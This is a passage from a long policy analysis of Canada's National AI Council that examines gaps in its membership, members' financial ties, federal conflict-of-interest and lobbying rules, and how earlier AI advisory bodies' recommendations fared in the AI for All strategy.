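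The two letters call for opposite tactics. In 2025 the signatories refused to take part in the consultation because they thought participating would lend legitimacy to "an outcome already decided". AI by All asks for a place inside the process. If a group joined the council, ministers could cite its presence as proof of consultation while ignoring what it said, which was the signatories' worry in 2025. If the group refused to join, the council would presumably still give its advice, but without the group's input.

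By May 2026 the complaint about industry's influence had reached general news coverage. Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* reports that critics thought the government's advisers leaned too much towards industry and the technology sector, and that public discussion had since shifted towards safety and social effects. Carney must have known of the criticism when he chose the council four months later. He may have thought that Bengio and Hadfield answered the concerns about safety, but nothing in the members' reported posts suggests a similar answer to those about social effects.

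### Unions and the separate council on labour

Unions have their own route to the government, the Artificial Intelligence and Labour Advisory Council. It includes representatives of 12 unions as well as Solomon, John Zerucelli, who is secretary of state for labour, and Senator Hassan Yussuff, a former head of the Canadian Labour Congress. CUPE, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, used the first meeting to ask for several changes:

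- privacy law that prohibits continuous surveillance of workers, and any monitoring of them on breaks, after hours or in places such as washrooms
- a ban on high-risk technology at work, such as systems that recognise faces or emotions
- a ban on automated systems for major employment decisions, such as discipline and dismissal
- a duty on employers to notify and consult unions before they introduce AI
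- better employment insurance for people who lose their jobs

CUPE's account of the meeting does not mention the National Council, and no large union appears to have commented publicly on the Council's membership. Union leaders may be content with their own council, or they may have had more urgent business that week.

Coleman (2026), in *They Put the Foxes on the AI Council and Called It Independent*, objects that the National Council includes no union leader, nurse, trucker or warehouse worker. Judging by the members' positions, this is correct. But the newsletter post is a polemic, and much of what it alleges about the members comes second-hand from a video.

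The unions' earlier response to AI for All suggests what a labour member might have added. In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (June 2026), the National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE) criticised the strategy for lacking strong legislation and enforceable rules. It also quoted the strategy's promise that workers should help to shape how AI enters their workplaces. It is hard to see how workers can do so if no one represents them on the council that advises on speeding up adoption, unless the labour council's views reach the prime minister in time.

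### Indigenous participation

The demand for a nation-to-nation process is different from the demand for more seats. AI by All cites section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which recognises and affirms existing Aboriginal and treaty rights. It also cites the federal act on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which requires the government to work with Indigenous Peoples to make federal laws consistent with the declaration. These laws treat First Nations, Inuit and Métis, many of whom have their own governments, as peoples with their own rights rather than as another interest group like business or youth.

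One Indigenous member could not speak for all Indigenous people in Canada. The country has more than 600 First Nations, whose interests in AI differ. One might want a data centre on its land for the revenue, while its neighbour might oppose the project because of the water it would use. Another might care most about who holds its members' health records or recordings of its elders' language.

A seat would also not replace the government's duty to consult. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2004 that the Crown must consult an Indigenous people when it is considering an action that might harm a right they hold or claim. A federal decision on a data centre or a power line could trigger this duty, but general advice from a council probably would not. The danger is that the council helps settle a national infrastructure plan before consultation starts, and Indigenous peoples are then consulted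 site by site, when only the details are still open.

An early, separate process with Indigenous governments therefore makes more sense than a single appointment, and the campaign seems to accept this. But an open letter cannot establish what those governments want. Some might consider an advisory council beneath their status and prefer to deal directly with the prime minister.

### Is a small expert body enough?

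The best argument for the present membership is that a small group can discuss a question properly. With 13 members, a two-hour meeting gives each about nine minutes to speak. The campaign names nine kinds of group besides Indigenous Peoples, and adding one seat for each would bring the council to 22 members and cut each member's time to about five and a half minutes. The groups overlap, so fewer people could cover them, but those people would be difficult to choose. A disability rights lawyer, for instance, may know little about the problems of young job-seekers. The government had already used a larger body, the 28-member task force, and may have wanted something different this time.

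Unlike an expert, a delegate may have to check with an organisation before changing his or her mind in a meeting. Groups with a delegate on the council might find it harder to criticise its advice. And the government would still choose who represented "civil society", so it could pick the organisations least likely to cause trouble.

Supporters of a small council can add that the missing groups have other ways to be heard. Unions sit on the labour council, artists have the Culture Council, and ISED describes another advisory group on the risks of AI systems across the economy. The National Council could also invite guests, and anyone can write to a minister.

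But the argument that unions have other channels to the government applies at least as well to the people who did get seats. The chief executive of CPP Investments and a former head of the National Bank do not need an advisory council to get a meeting with the finance minister. Investors may still deserve their seats because of what they know, but the missing groups can qualify on that basis too.

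Suppose the government asked how AI could shorten the wait for disability benefits. Pichette could advise on buying the system, Lamarre on reorganising the work around it, Bengio on how the model might fail and Hadfield on the rules for appeals. A disability organisation might know that people with fluctuating conditions often describe their good days on the form, so a system trained on past decisions could wrongly reject them. Officials in the benefits department may know this too and could brief the council, but a member from the organisation could also ask at the start whether the form was the real cause of the delay.

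The separate councils also split up questions that depend on each other. The National Council advises on how to speed up adoption, and the labour council hears how adoption affects workers, so neither alone is well placed to weigh policies that affect both. For example, if employers had to consult unions before introducing AI, adoption might slow down at first, but it might also go more smoothly because workers would have less reason to resist it.

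The PMO justifies the National Council on the grounds that AI cuts across departments. The unions' demands do too, since CUPE's list involves privacy law, labour standards and employment insurance, which several ministers share. By the government's reasoning, these demands should also go to someone who can direct all of those ministers, but the labour council's reported members include only an AI minister and a secretary of state.

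The case for adding a few members is therefore stronger than the case for giving every group a seat. Two or three more members, chosen for direct knowledge of work, disability or civil liberties, would bring the council to a manageable 15 or 16. Carney could also send any question that affects jobs to the labour council and the National Council at the same time, and read both answers before deciding. This would take few resources and no new appointments, though unions would have to trust him to read both.

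## Members' interests and the council's independence

In the launch release, the government promises "independent, practical advice" from the National Council but does not define "independent". The word could mean that members are free of the government that chose them, that they are free of the industry they advise on, or that they don't need the public money their advice might direct. These kinds of independence often don't go together. A wealthy investor doesn't need a federal grant but may own shares in companies that want one. The head of a research institute may own no shares and still need ministers to renew the institute's funding.

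An interest is any job, investment, grant or relationship that gives a member a reason to prefer one answer to another. Having one is not evidence of misconduct.

### Ties to the government

Pitfield is the member closest to Carney politically. He was Carney's principal secretary and is now a senator, a position filled on a prime minister's recommendation. But senators can stay until age 75 and no prime minister can dismiss them, so Pitfield can disagree with Carney more safely now than when he worked for him.

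Pichette has less freedom because the government employs him and his council seat depends on his job at the Digital Transformation Agency. If the council discussed how well departments buy and use AI, he would partly be judging his own agency. This tie is at least obvious, since he sits on the council ex officio.

### What the members have at stake

The government does not appear to have published a register of members' interests. The table lists ties found on company or official pages or in established news reports, and the subjects each is most relevant to. It leaves out Coleman's second-hand allegations.

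| Member | Tie | Independence from | Subjects most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Co-founder, Intrepid Growth Partners | Industry | National champions, adoption |
| Yoshua Bengio | Founder, LawZero, which has government funding | Public money | Safety |
| Sanja Fidler | Founder, Veeda AI | Industry | National champions, compute |
| John Graham | Chief executive, CPP Investments | Industry | Infrastructure, national champions |
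| Gillian Hadfield | Part-time researcher, Google | Industry | Safety, infrastructure |
| Jordan Jacobs | Co-founder, Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere | Industry | National champions, public services |
| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser, McKinsey | Industry, public money | Adoption, public services |
| Patrick Pichette | Chief executive, Digital Transformation Agency | Government | Public services |
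| Valérie Pisano | Chief executive, Mila, which has federal funding | Public money | Research, safety |
| Thomas Pitfield | Former principal secretary to Carney | Government | Democracy |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder, Cloudflare | Industry | Infrastructure, safety |

Thomas and Vachon, who have no reported current posts, may well have interests that a proper register would show.

Jacobs has the best-documented commercial interest. The University of Toronto's *Jordan Jacobs on AI's 'profound' implications, responsible development* names him as a backer of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. His firm co-led a US$500 million investment that valued Cohere at US$6.8 billion, according to OODA Loop's *AI start-up Cohere raises $500mn as it challenges OpenAI for business clients*. Federal decisions matter a good deal to Cohere. The IJF, a Canadian investigative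 news organisation, reports that the company had already received $240 million in public money towards a $725 million computing project.

In a blog post about a G7 summit, Radical Ventures also took a position on one of the council's subjects, arguing that governments must buy technology faster. It welcomed a commitment by Canada and the UK to work with Cohere. Radical would profit if Ottawa took this advice, but the advice could still be right. Members of the older Advisory Council had also complained about procurement.

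Inovia Capital, Pichette's former firm, was the other lead investor in that Cohere round. Venture capital partners sometimes keep a share of their funds' profits after they leave, but nothing public shows whether Pichette did.

Agrawal's and Fidler's interests are similar to Jacobs' but less tied to one known company. Riehl links to BetaKit reports that Intrepid raised US$525 million for its first AI fund and that Fidler launched Veeda. A fund that invests in AI companies could gain from almost any programme that helps them grow, while a start-up might want cheap compute most.

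McKinsey sells advice on the kind of reorganisation that Lamarre recommends in *Rewired*, and its customers include governments. In 2024 the Auditor General found that federal bodies had awarded McKinsey 97 contracts worth $209 million between 2011 and early 2023.

Zatlyn and Hadfield have ties to American companies with a stake in how the government defines "sovereign" infrastructure. Cloudflare and Google could compete for government business if any data centre on Canadian soil qualified, but they might lose out if the government required Canadian ownership. Hadfield's tie is probably weaker, because she has a part-time research post at Google, whereas Zatlyn co-founded Cloudflare and presumably still owns part of it.

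Bengio and Pisano both lead organisations with an interest in public funding. BetaKit reported that Bengio's LawZero had $300 million in backing from Canada and Germany, and that Pisano's Mila was negotiating new federal funding after the government gave it work on open-source AI. Neither organisation pays out profits, but both need the goodwill of the government their leaders advise. Bengio is famous enough to find other funders and has usually been willing to criticise AI policy. Pisano may be in a more awkward position, since she could have to criticise ministers while asking their officials for money.

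### CPP Investments and its duty to contributors

Graham's main interest is the legal duty of CPP Investments, which manages the money that the Canada Pension Plan does not need for current pensions. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act requires it to manage this money in the best interests of contributors and beneficiaries, and to seek the maximum return "without undue risk of loss". The act does not require it to develop the Canadian economy. Parliament cannot change these terms alone, because amendments also need the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population.

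In March 2024 more than 90 executives signed an open letter asking finance ministers to encourage pension funds to invest more in Canada. AI strengthens their argument, since data centres cost billions and pension funds can wait decades for a return. CPP Investments is willing to invest in data centres. In 2024 it joined the investment firm Blackstone in buying AirTrunk, an Australian company that builds them.

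The difficulty is that a Canadian investment might earn less than a foreign one. Suppose a data centre in Alberta earned 6% a year and one in Australia, with similar risk, earned 8%. On an investment of $1 billion, choosing Alberta would cost contributors about $20 million in the first year, and CPP Investments would struggle to justify this under the act. A subsidy could close the gap, but taxpayers would then pay the $20 million. There is also a case for investing abroad even when returns are equal, because contributors' wages already depend on the Canadian economy. If the fund invested mostly in Canada, a recession there could reduce both their wages and the fund's returns.

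Graham's duty helps him resist such pressure, but it also gives him a reason to favour generous terms for investors in Canadian infrastructure. Most of any gain would go to millions of contributors rather than to him, so his interest is easier to defend than a private shareholder's. The other members should still treat his advice on subsidies as coming from an investor.

### Which rules reach the members

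The strictest federal rules are in the Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest Act* (2006). It applies to "public office holders", including ministers, their staff, ministerial advisers and people the Governor in Council appoints by order in council. Democracy Watch (2026), which campaigns for tougher ethics laws, says there are almost 3,000 senior cabinet appointees.

The Conflict of Interest Act probably does not cover most of the members in their council work. Its definition of "ministerial adviser" includes part-time and unpaid advisers, but only those who hold a position in a minister's office. The council's members advise the prime minister, but none has been reported to hold a position in his office. The act also covers people appointed by order in council, but the launch release does not mention such an order. The government can designate further people under the act, but nothing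 public suggests that it has designated the members.

Pichette is the likely exception, since the Governor in Council normally appoints the heads of federal agencies. If so, he would have to disclose his assets to the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner. He would also have to sell any assets that government decisions could affect, or place them in a blind trust, which an outside manager runs without telling the owner. Graham is probably not covered, because CPP Investments' board appoints its chief executive.

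Cabinet could bring the other members under the act by appointing them formally. As part-time members without a salary, they would have to avoid conflicts of interest and leave discussions in which they had one, but they would not have to report their assets. The stricter rules for "reporting public office holders" would be unworkable for this council. They restrict outside activities so tightly that the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner (2025) has asked for power to approve more such activities. Under these rules, Agrawal could hardly keep running a fund, and Zatlyn would have to leave Cloudflare.

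Even formal appointment would leave a large gap in the conflict-of-interest rules for members. Under the act, a private interest does not include an interest in a decision that is "of general application" or that affects someone as part of a broad class. Democracy Watch calls this exclusion a "huge loophole". Much of the council's advice will concern decisions that fall under it.

In April 2026, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics recommended in its *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026) narrowing the exclusion for prime ministers, ministers and parliamentary secretaries, and adding a ban on apparent conflicts. None of its 20 recommendations would extend the act to outside advisers, so adopting them all would change nothing for most of the council. The committee's Liberal members dissented because they thought several recommendations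 targeted Carney, according to The Globe and Mail's *Prime ministers should have to sell assets and divest from tax havens* (2026).

The Lobbying Act is a separate law with its own definition of a public office holder. It requires people to register when they are paid to lobby federal officials, for instance about a policy or a grant. According to *Public Law in Canada Lobbying And Ethics* (2023), the Act does not cover volunteers, and a court has ruled that it does not matter who started the conversation. An invitation from Carney would therefore not by itself exempt a member. But a member who gave a personal opinion without pay would probably not be lobbying, even if the member's company stood to gain.

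The IJF found that Cohere registered to lobby nine federal bodies, including the Prime Minister's Office, about AI and Canada's role at the G7 summit. If one of Cohere's investors raised the same subject on the National Council, there might be no public record. The older Advisory Council, whose members include Cohere's head of government affairs according to ISED's *Member biographies*, handles this better because it has a published recusal rule.

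Pitfield is also subject to the Senate's ethics code. Senators may keep outside business interests, but they must disclose them to the Senate Ethics Officer, who publishes a summary. If they have a private interest in a matter before the Senate, they must declare it and stay out of the debate and vote. It is less clear how the code applies to work on an advisory council. Still, the summary gives the public more information about Pitfield's interests than is available for most other council members.

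### The screen around the prime minister

Much tighter rules apply to Carney, who receives the council's advice. He chaired Brookfield Asset Management before he entered politics, and a conflict-of-interest screen now keeps him out of certain decisions involving Brookfield, the payments company Stripe or companies they control.

Michael Sabia, the Clerk of the Privy Council, described the process to the ethics committee in a statement published in the Government of Canada's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2025). Departments flag a file, Privy Council Office officials investigate it, and Sabia decides whether the screen applies. The prime minister's chief of staff must then agree. While a decision is pending, officials keep the file from Carney as a precaution. They had settled 13 cases by November 2025 and applied the screen in six. By June 2026 Carney had stayed out of at least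 17 deliberations, including those on the nuclear energy strategy, according to Osman's *Carney abstained from at least 17 government deliberations over potential conflicts* (2026).

The screen could complicate the council's work on infrastructure, because Brookfield invests heavily in data centres. If the council wanted to advise on a Brookfield project, Carney should not learn about the file until the government had announced its decision, even though he helps set the council's agenda. The PCO sends screened decisions to another minister, Dominic LeBlanc, and could presumably send him the advice as well.

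Broad advice on Canadian control of data centres would be more likely to reach Carney. The screen did not apply in seven cases. Two were general tax measures, and the other five involved no direct interaction with the companies.

### An investor advises on a growth fund

Suppose a council member is a partner in a venture capital firm whose fund owns 10% of a $1 billion AI company, a stake worth $100 million, and Carney asks the council how a new federal growth fund should choose its investments. If the growth fund later bought new shares in that company at a price that valued its existing shares at $1.2 billion, the firm's stake would be worth $120 million on paper. Venture firms often keep about a fifth of their funds' profits, which would be $4 million of this $20 million gain. A partner entitled to a quarter of that would stand to gain $1 million.

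The law would probably not require the member to disclose anything. The Conflict of Interest Act would not apply unless the member had been formally appointed. Even then, rules for choosing among all Canadian AI companies might count as a matter of general application, which the Act exempts. The Lobbying Act would not cover unpaid personal advice, and the council has no published conflict rule.

A useful declaration would need to include:

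- companies in which the member or close family has a stake, directly or through a fund, and its rough size
- any right to a share of a fund's profits, including one kept from a former job
- paid and unpaid positions, such as board seats and advisory roles
- whether any of the companies expects to raise money soon or to approach the growth fund

The last item matters because information can be valuable even to a member with no influence. If a company learned early that the fund would require $50 million in annual revenue, it could delay selling shares until it qualified.

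The member should not have to leave every discussion. An investor may know more than anyone else on the council about whether Canadian companies struggle to raise large sums at home, and disclosure would be enough for that discussion. If the council ever discussed investing in the member's own company, the member should neither attend nor receive the papers.

Eligibility rules are harder to handle. A fund reserved for Canadian companies that build large language models would have a generally worded rule, but few companies besides Cohere would qualify. A sensible compromise would let the member answer questions about such a rule but leave before the others agreed on a recommendation.

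### How much the conflicts matter

Canada's AI sector is so small that a council without ties to it would probably know little about it. People learn how AI companies grow by founding, financing or studying them, and most of these activities create an interest. Sabia made a similar point about public office when he told the committee that the act and tools like screens help the government attract people from the private sector.

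Members' interests also differ, which gives them some reason to challenge each other. Zatlyn's company might prefer a loose definition of Canadian control, while Jacobs' company might gain from a strict one that favoured Cohere. Members have less reason to challenge each other where their interests align. Several could gain from more public money for AI companies, and none has an obvious financial reason to oppose it.

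The government can also answer that ministers make the decisions. Conservative MP Shuv Majumdar drew the same distinction between advising and deciding when Carney's chief of staff compared the prime minister's ethics screen with that of Nigel Wright, Stephen Harper's former chief of staff. In Unpublished's *Carney's chief of staff draws rebuke for comparing prime minister's ethics screen* (2025), Majumdar says there is "a very different standard" for a prime minister who decides and an adviser who advises. This is a fair argument for lighter rules for advisers, but hardly for none, since Wright had a screen too and ministers can allow for an adviser's interest only if they know about it.

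Coleman is much harsher on the council, saying that the same circle writes the plan, advises on it and then collects the contracts. He has a point about the plan, because Agrawal and Pichette sat on the AI Strategy Task Force, but he gives no evidence that any member has won a contract through the council. His demand that the government publish every conflict of interest is reasonable even without that accusation.

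Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, already does something close to this by publishing the *CST register of members' interests*. One member's entry lists several AI companies and unpaid posts, and gives the date one interest ended. No member had to leave the council merely for having such interests.

However, a register depends on what members declare. Matt Clifford, an adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, did not declare a role at an AI investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any meetings of the fund's advisory board or given advice on any AI company. Even if all of this is true, the role would still belong in a register, because readers cannot judge whether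 a tie matters if they don't know about it.

Canada could adopt such a register without new legislation. The PCO already runs a far more demanding process for Carney, and keeping a list for 13 people would take little work. Investors might object to revealing unannounced deals, but they could give those details to the PCO in confidence and publish the rest.

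## Earlier federal AI advisory bodies and what became of their advice

The federal government had been taking advice from outside AI experts for seven years when Carney set up the National Council. Four bodies besides the National Council and the Culture Council have advised the government or begun to, and only the AI Strategy Task Force has finished its work.

| Body | Start | Task | Members | Whom it advises | Status |
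|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on AI | May 2019 | Canada's AI strengths, growth and values | 11 | The minister responsible for ISED | Continuing |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | February 2025 | Risks of AI systems and how to address them | 10 | The same minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Continuing |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 | Recommendations for the new strategy | 28 | The AI minister | Finished |
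| AI and Labour Advisory Council | First met October 2026 | Effects of AI on jobs and workers | 12 unions, Solomon, Zerucelli and Yussuff | The AI minister | Continuing |

### The three continuing bodies

Navdeep Bains, then innovation minister, announced the Advisory Council in Paris on 14 May 2019. He wanted to know how Canada could build on its strengths in AI, create growth that benefits everyone and keep the technology in line with Canadian values. The Government of Canada (2019) named 15 members, including Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton. Yoshua Bengio and Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada, co-chaired the council.

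In early 2025 the government changed the council's membership to hear more from industry. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*, reported that the government had added executives from Cohere, Canadian Tire, the consulting firm CGI and AltaML, an AI company in Edmonton. Business held five of the 15 seats in 2019 and holds five of the 11 on ISED's current list, so its share has grown from a third to nearly half. The loss of expertise in ethics and law is at least as important. Four of the original members worked mainly in those fields, and nobody on the current list does.

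In February 2025, safety went to a new group, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group (the safety group). It advises the minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body that studies AI risks and evaluates AI models. Bengio chairs it, and most of the other nine members are university computer scientists. According to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, the group's subjects include emerging risks, CAISI's priorities and developments in AI governance abroad. The group is supposed to meet every six to eight weeks, so it should have met roughly a dozen times or more by now. But ISED's page on the group has no meeting summaries, so outsiders cannot tell what it advised or whether anyone acted on the advice.

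Hemmadi thought the split reflected two government priorities, getting more people to use AI and building public trust in it. A drawback is that the Advisory Council can discuss faster adoption with only one or two people present who also follow the risks closely. Bengio and Elissa Strome, who runs the older AI strategy's programmes at CIFAR, sit on both bodies.

The AI and labour group that The Canadian Press mentioned in its report on the National Council is the AI and Labour Advisory Council. Solomon announced plans for it in spring 2026, after meeting more than a dozen unions. His office calls it a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry" (BetaKit, *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*). It is separate from the Tripartite Advisory Council of March 2026, which deals with labour policy in general and includes employers as well as unions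 (Employment and Social Development Canada, *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy*, 2026).

PIPSC, a union of professionals in the federal public service, has asked for a permanent joint committee to monitor and oversee the use of AI in the public sector, and for seats for unions and community groups on the government's AI advisory committee. The labour council can advise on AI in the public service, but it has no reported power to oversee departments.

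### Overlapping subjects and members

The National Council's six subjects cover most of what the continuing bodies do. For example, if the government wanted advice on whether hospitals should use AI to decide which emergency patients to see first, the Advisory Council could address adoption, the safety group could address risk, and the labour council could address nurses' work. The National Council could address all three. The government has not published a rule on which body it would ask first, or on whether the bodies would see each other's advice.

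Nine people have sat on more than one of the expert bodies:

- Bengio: the Advisory Council, the safety group and the National Council
- Valérie Pisano: the Advisory Council and the National Council
- Strome: the Advisory Council and the safety group
- Olivier Blais, Diane Gutiw and Natiea Vinson: the Advisory Council and the task force
- Joelle Pineau: the safety group and the task force
- Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette: the task force and the National Council

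These overlaps help the bodies share information, since Bengio can tell the National Council what the safety group thinks. They also mean the government has fewer advisers than one might expect from the number of bodies. If the safety group disagreed with Bengio, Carney might hear only Bengio's side, because no other member of the group sits on the National Council.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) writes that the National Council's work will "build on, rather than replace" the contributions of the Advisory Council and the safety group. This means at least that both will continue. ISED also describes the new council as a source of additional expertise for its own work on AI for All, which suggests that the department, as well as the prime minister, expects to use the council's advice. ISED does not explain whether "build on" means that the new members will start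 from the older bodies' advice or only that they will work on the same subjects, and it does not divide those subjects among the three bodies.

Members of the safety group serve two-year terms, so the first appointments run out around February 2027. If the government lets them lapse, the National Council will have replaced the group in practice.

### How the government ran the 2025 consultation

Solomon announced the task force on 26 September 2025 and expected its members' ideas in November, according to the law firm Miller Thomson. Each member was to consult their network on one of eight themes. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists four members under safe AI and public trust, and ten under adoption, commercialisation and scaling up companies.

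The task force's membership drew criticism at once. Scassa, a law professor who had sat on the first Advisory Council, recounts that it had no Black members, although AI systems can discriminate by race. A large group of Black scholars complained to Carney, Solomon and the other party leaders, and the government hurriedly added a Black law student.

It made no such concession to the civil society groups that boycotted the consultation. In a BetaKit opinion piece, *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost writes that the groups had asked for more time, a more equitable task force and a rewritten survey. Attard-Frost adds that many of the questions were hard to answer without specialised knowledge.

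The complaint about the survey has some merit. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026) reprints all 26 questions. The department asked what supports "would make our champions own the podium" but never asked whether Ottawa should have national champions at all. Still, it did invite people to name the regulations Canada needs, and many respondents called for strict ones.

The headline figures are an uncertain guide to who took part. The 35% share for information technology and cybersecurity represents 645 of the 1,860 people who named a sector, but more than 11,300 took part, so the technology sector may have been a much smaller share of the total. The low numbers from Québec and among young people are more worrying. Only 7.6% of the 3,132 people who gave a location were in Québec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population, and only 120 of the 3,146 who gave their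 age were under 25.

Solomon answered complaints about speed by saying that Canada could not wait, according to Global News' *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will analyze impact on jobs*. He had promised the strategy by the end of 2025, but it came out on 4 June 2026, seven months after the consultation closed. In hindsight, the government could have given the public another month without doing much harm. Solomon could not have been sure of that in October, but he must have known by the new year, and he could have reopened the consultation then. Instead he met selected groups, including unions, environmentalists and young people. This was better than nothing, but it meant that the minister chose whom to hear.

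ISED deserves credit for publishing the raw public responses and every task force report. Scassa argues that this should become standard practice.

### Moonshots and cheap data centres

The task force is the best available test of whether advice changes policy, because ISED released these reports four months before AI for All and anyone can compare the two. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* summarises all 32 reports, and *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives more detail on several.

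Agrawal proposed five "moonshots", each with a single goal that would help many Canadians, that nobody could reach without AI and that private companies would not deliver alone. In health care, for example, he wanted to cut the wait between referral and treatment tenfold, so a 30-week wait would become three weeks. He argued that companies spend too little on such experiments because they worry about regulators and about helping their competitors.

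In AI for All, ISED announces an AI missions programme that starts with $200 million for better health. Each mission is to tackle one problem, like a moonshot, but the government has funded one project rather than five. The government promises "clear, measurable targets" for missions but gives none for this one. It hopes for shorter waits in emergency rooms, for example, without saying how much shorter or by when.

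The missing target matters because it was the core of Agrawal's idea. In *Canada Needs an AI ‘Moonshot’*, Agrawal complains that AI policy too often focuses on tools, such as models and computing infrastructure, and not on what Canadians want AI to achieve. AI for All still puts a good deal of emphasis on tools, with $700 million for affordable compute for smaller companies compared with $200 million for the health mission.

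Pichette wanted Canada to declare that it would become the world's lowest-cost provider of safe data centres, serving countries that care about control over their AI and data. The government accepted, at most, his view of Canada's advantages. In AI for All, ISED likewise argues that a cold climate gives Canada a "built-in cost advantage", but it does not adopt the goal of being cheapest. It also plans the large data centres that it will support mainly for Canadian clients rather than foreign ones.

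Ottawa followed Pichette's more specific advice even less. Pichette, who was still at Inovia, an investor in Cohere, asked the government to name Cohere as its national champion in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and to give it public service and defence contracts worth over $1 billion each. In AI for All, ISED praises Cohere and says it wants the government to be a major customer for Canadian AI companies, but it does not commit to any such contracts.

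Pichette also wanted the law to require the eight largest pension funds to invest in Canadian technology, eventually committing 5% of their assets. AI for All has no such requirement. Pichette now sits on the National Council with the head of CPP Investments, one of the eight funds.

### Advice on safety and rights

Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, recommended sorting uses of AI by risk and drawing "red lines" around those too dangerous to allow. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto, proposed similar "no go areas". Both modelled their proposals on the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses outright. The government did not adopt this idea, and ISED's AI for All sets out no prohibited uses. The government plans a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products. Certification does little for people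 who don't choose the product themselves, such as a job applicant screened by an employer's bad AI tool.

Wells also wanted an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI. AI for All does not provide for one. The nearest measure is $50 million for CAISI, partly to evaluate AI models, but CAISI could find that a model works well even while a department was using it to make unfair decisions.

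The government weakened a third recommendation. Taylor Owen, who directs the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, wanted privacy law to require human review of important automated decisions. In AI for All, ISED promises human oversight of "meaningful decisions" in federal services, but not in private companies. Someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system would therefore gain no new right to have a person look at the case. Owen also wanted the law to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. ISED promises only to "work on AI transparency", for example through watermarks on AI-generated content. The new privacy law that the government promises could still include both rules.

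Some advice on protecting people did better. Adeyemi asked for a chatbot safety law to protect young people, like one in California, and the government promises online safety laws and legal tools to make chatbots safe. But the government had been working on online harms for years, so it may already have been open to the idea.

Some of the softening happened before the strategy came out. ISED mentions "tiered risk assessments" and "trust labels" in its summary of the task force's safety advice, but not red lines or Wells's regulator. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, ran the task force reports through two AI models and got different results from ISED's. According to Scassa, Geist thinks the department toned down the reports to suggest more agreement than there was.

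ISED had used four AI models, including one from Cohere, and human reviewers checked the results. It reports a success rate of at least 90% in sorting the public's answers by meaning. With about 64,600 answers, a 10% error rate would misplace more than 6,000. That would hardly change the main themes, but it could hide an unusual proposal. ISED also warns that its conclusions are summaries and do not give a "granular view". The warning is fair, but it does not answer Geist's criticism, because a short summary can still report a disagreement.

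ISED found a "general consensus" in the public's answers in favour of certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy. Scassa considers this consensus convenient and close to where the government was probably heading anyway, because such tools amount to self-regulation unless a law backs them. Four months later, the government promised certification and literacy programmes in AI for All, but no general AI law.

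### Agreement and influence

Other recommendations had equally mixed results, as the table shows.

| Task force member | Recommendation | Nearest measure in AI for All |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Bowling, University of Alberta | Expand the programme of AI research chairs | From 130 chairs to nearly 200 |
| Sam Ramadori, LawZero | A coalition of middle powers that pools capital, compute and research | Expansion of an alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 |
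| Michael Serbinis, League | Three new investment funds worth $9 billion | One $500 million growth fund, with possible help from a sovereign wealth fund |
| Daniel Debow, Build Canada | Defer capital gains tax for people who reinvest in private Canadian companies | A promise to explore ways of encouraging reinvestment |
| Natiea Vinson, First Nations Technology Council | $5.2 billion for First Nations connectivity, and a share of federal compute money for Indigenous governments | General expansion of fibre and satellite links, with no sum or share set aside |

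None of these matches proves that a task force member changed the government's mind. ISED describes the alliance in much the same terms as Ramadori did, but Canada and Germany launched it only about three months after the task force's reports were due, so officials may well have been negotiating it while he was writing. Another member, Cari Covent, proposed "AI Mission Canada" programmes that would include tools to cut hospital waits, and these are at least as close to the health mission as Agrawal's moonshots are.

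The members also disagreed so much that almost any strategy would have matched somebody's advice. BetaKit reported that Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser, found that they mostly agreed on the problems but not on the solutions. Debow, for instance, wanted light rules and no revival of the failed AI and Data Act, while Wells wanted red lines and a regulator. The government's choice was much closer to Debow's advice. He may have persuaded ministers, or they may have already decided against a general AI law.

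A draft or briefing note showing that officials changed a measure after reading a report would be better evidence of influence, but none appears to be public. The comparison does show that the government took up broad ideas that suited its economic plans, usually with less money or a vaguer target than the member had wanted. It was more reluctant to accept advice that would have bound it or companies by law, such as Pichette's pension rule and Wells's red lines.

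David Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto, advised the government to avoid creating new agencies and structures for AI. He recommended setting up one temporary group to study other countries' strategies and write a better plan for Canada. The government has since created a Digital Transformation Agency, a labour council, a Culture Council and the National Council.

Agrawal and Pichette can use their seats on the National Council to press for what the government left out, such as a measurable health target. Wells, Adeyemi and Owen have no seats, so their proposals will probably come up only if Carney asks about them or another member, most likely Bengio or Gillian Hadfield, argues for them.

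## The advisory council on AI and culture

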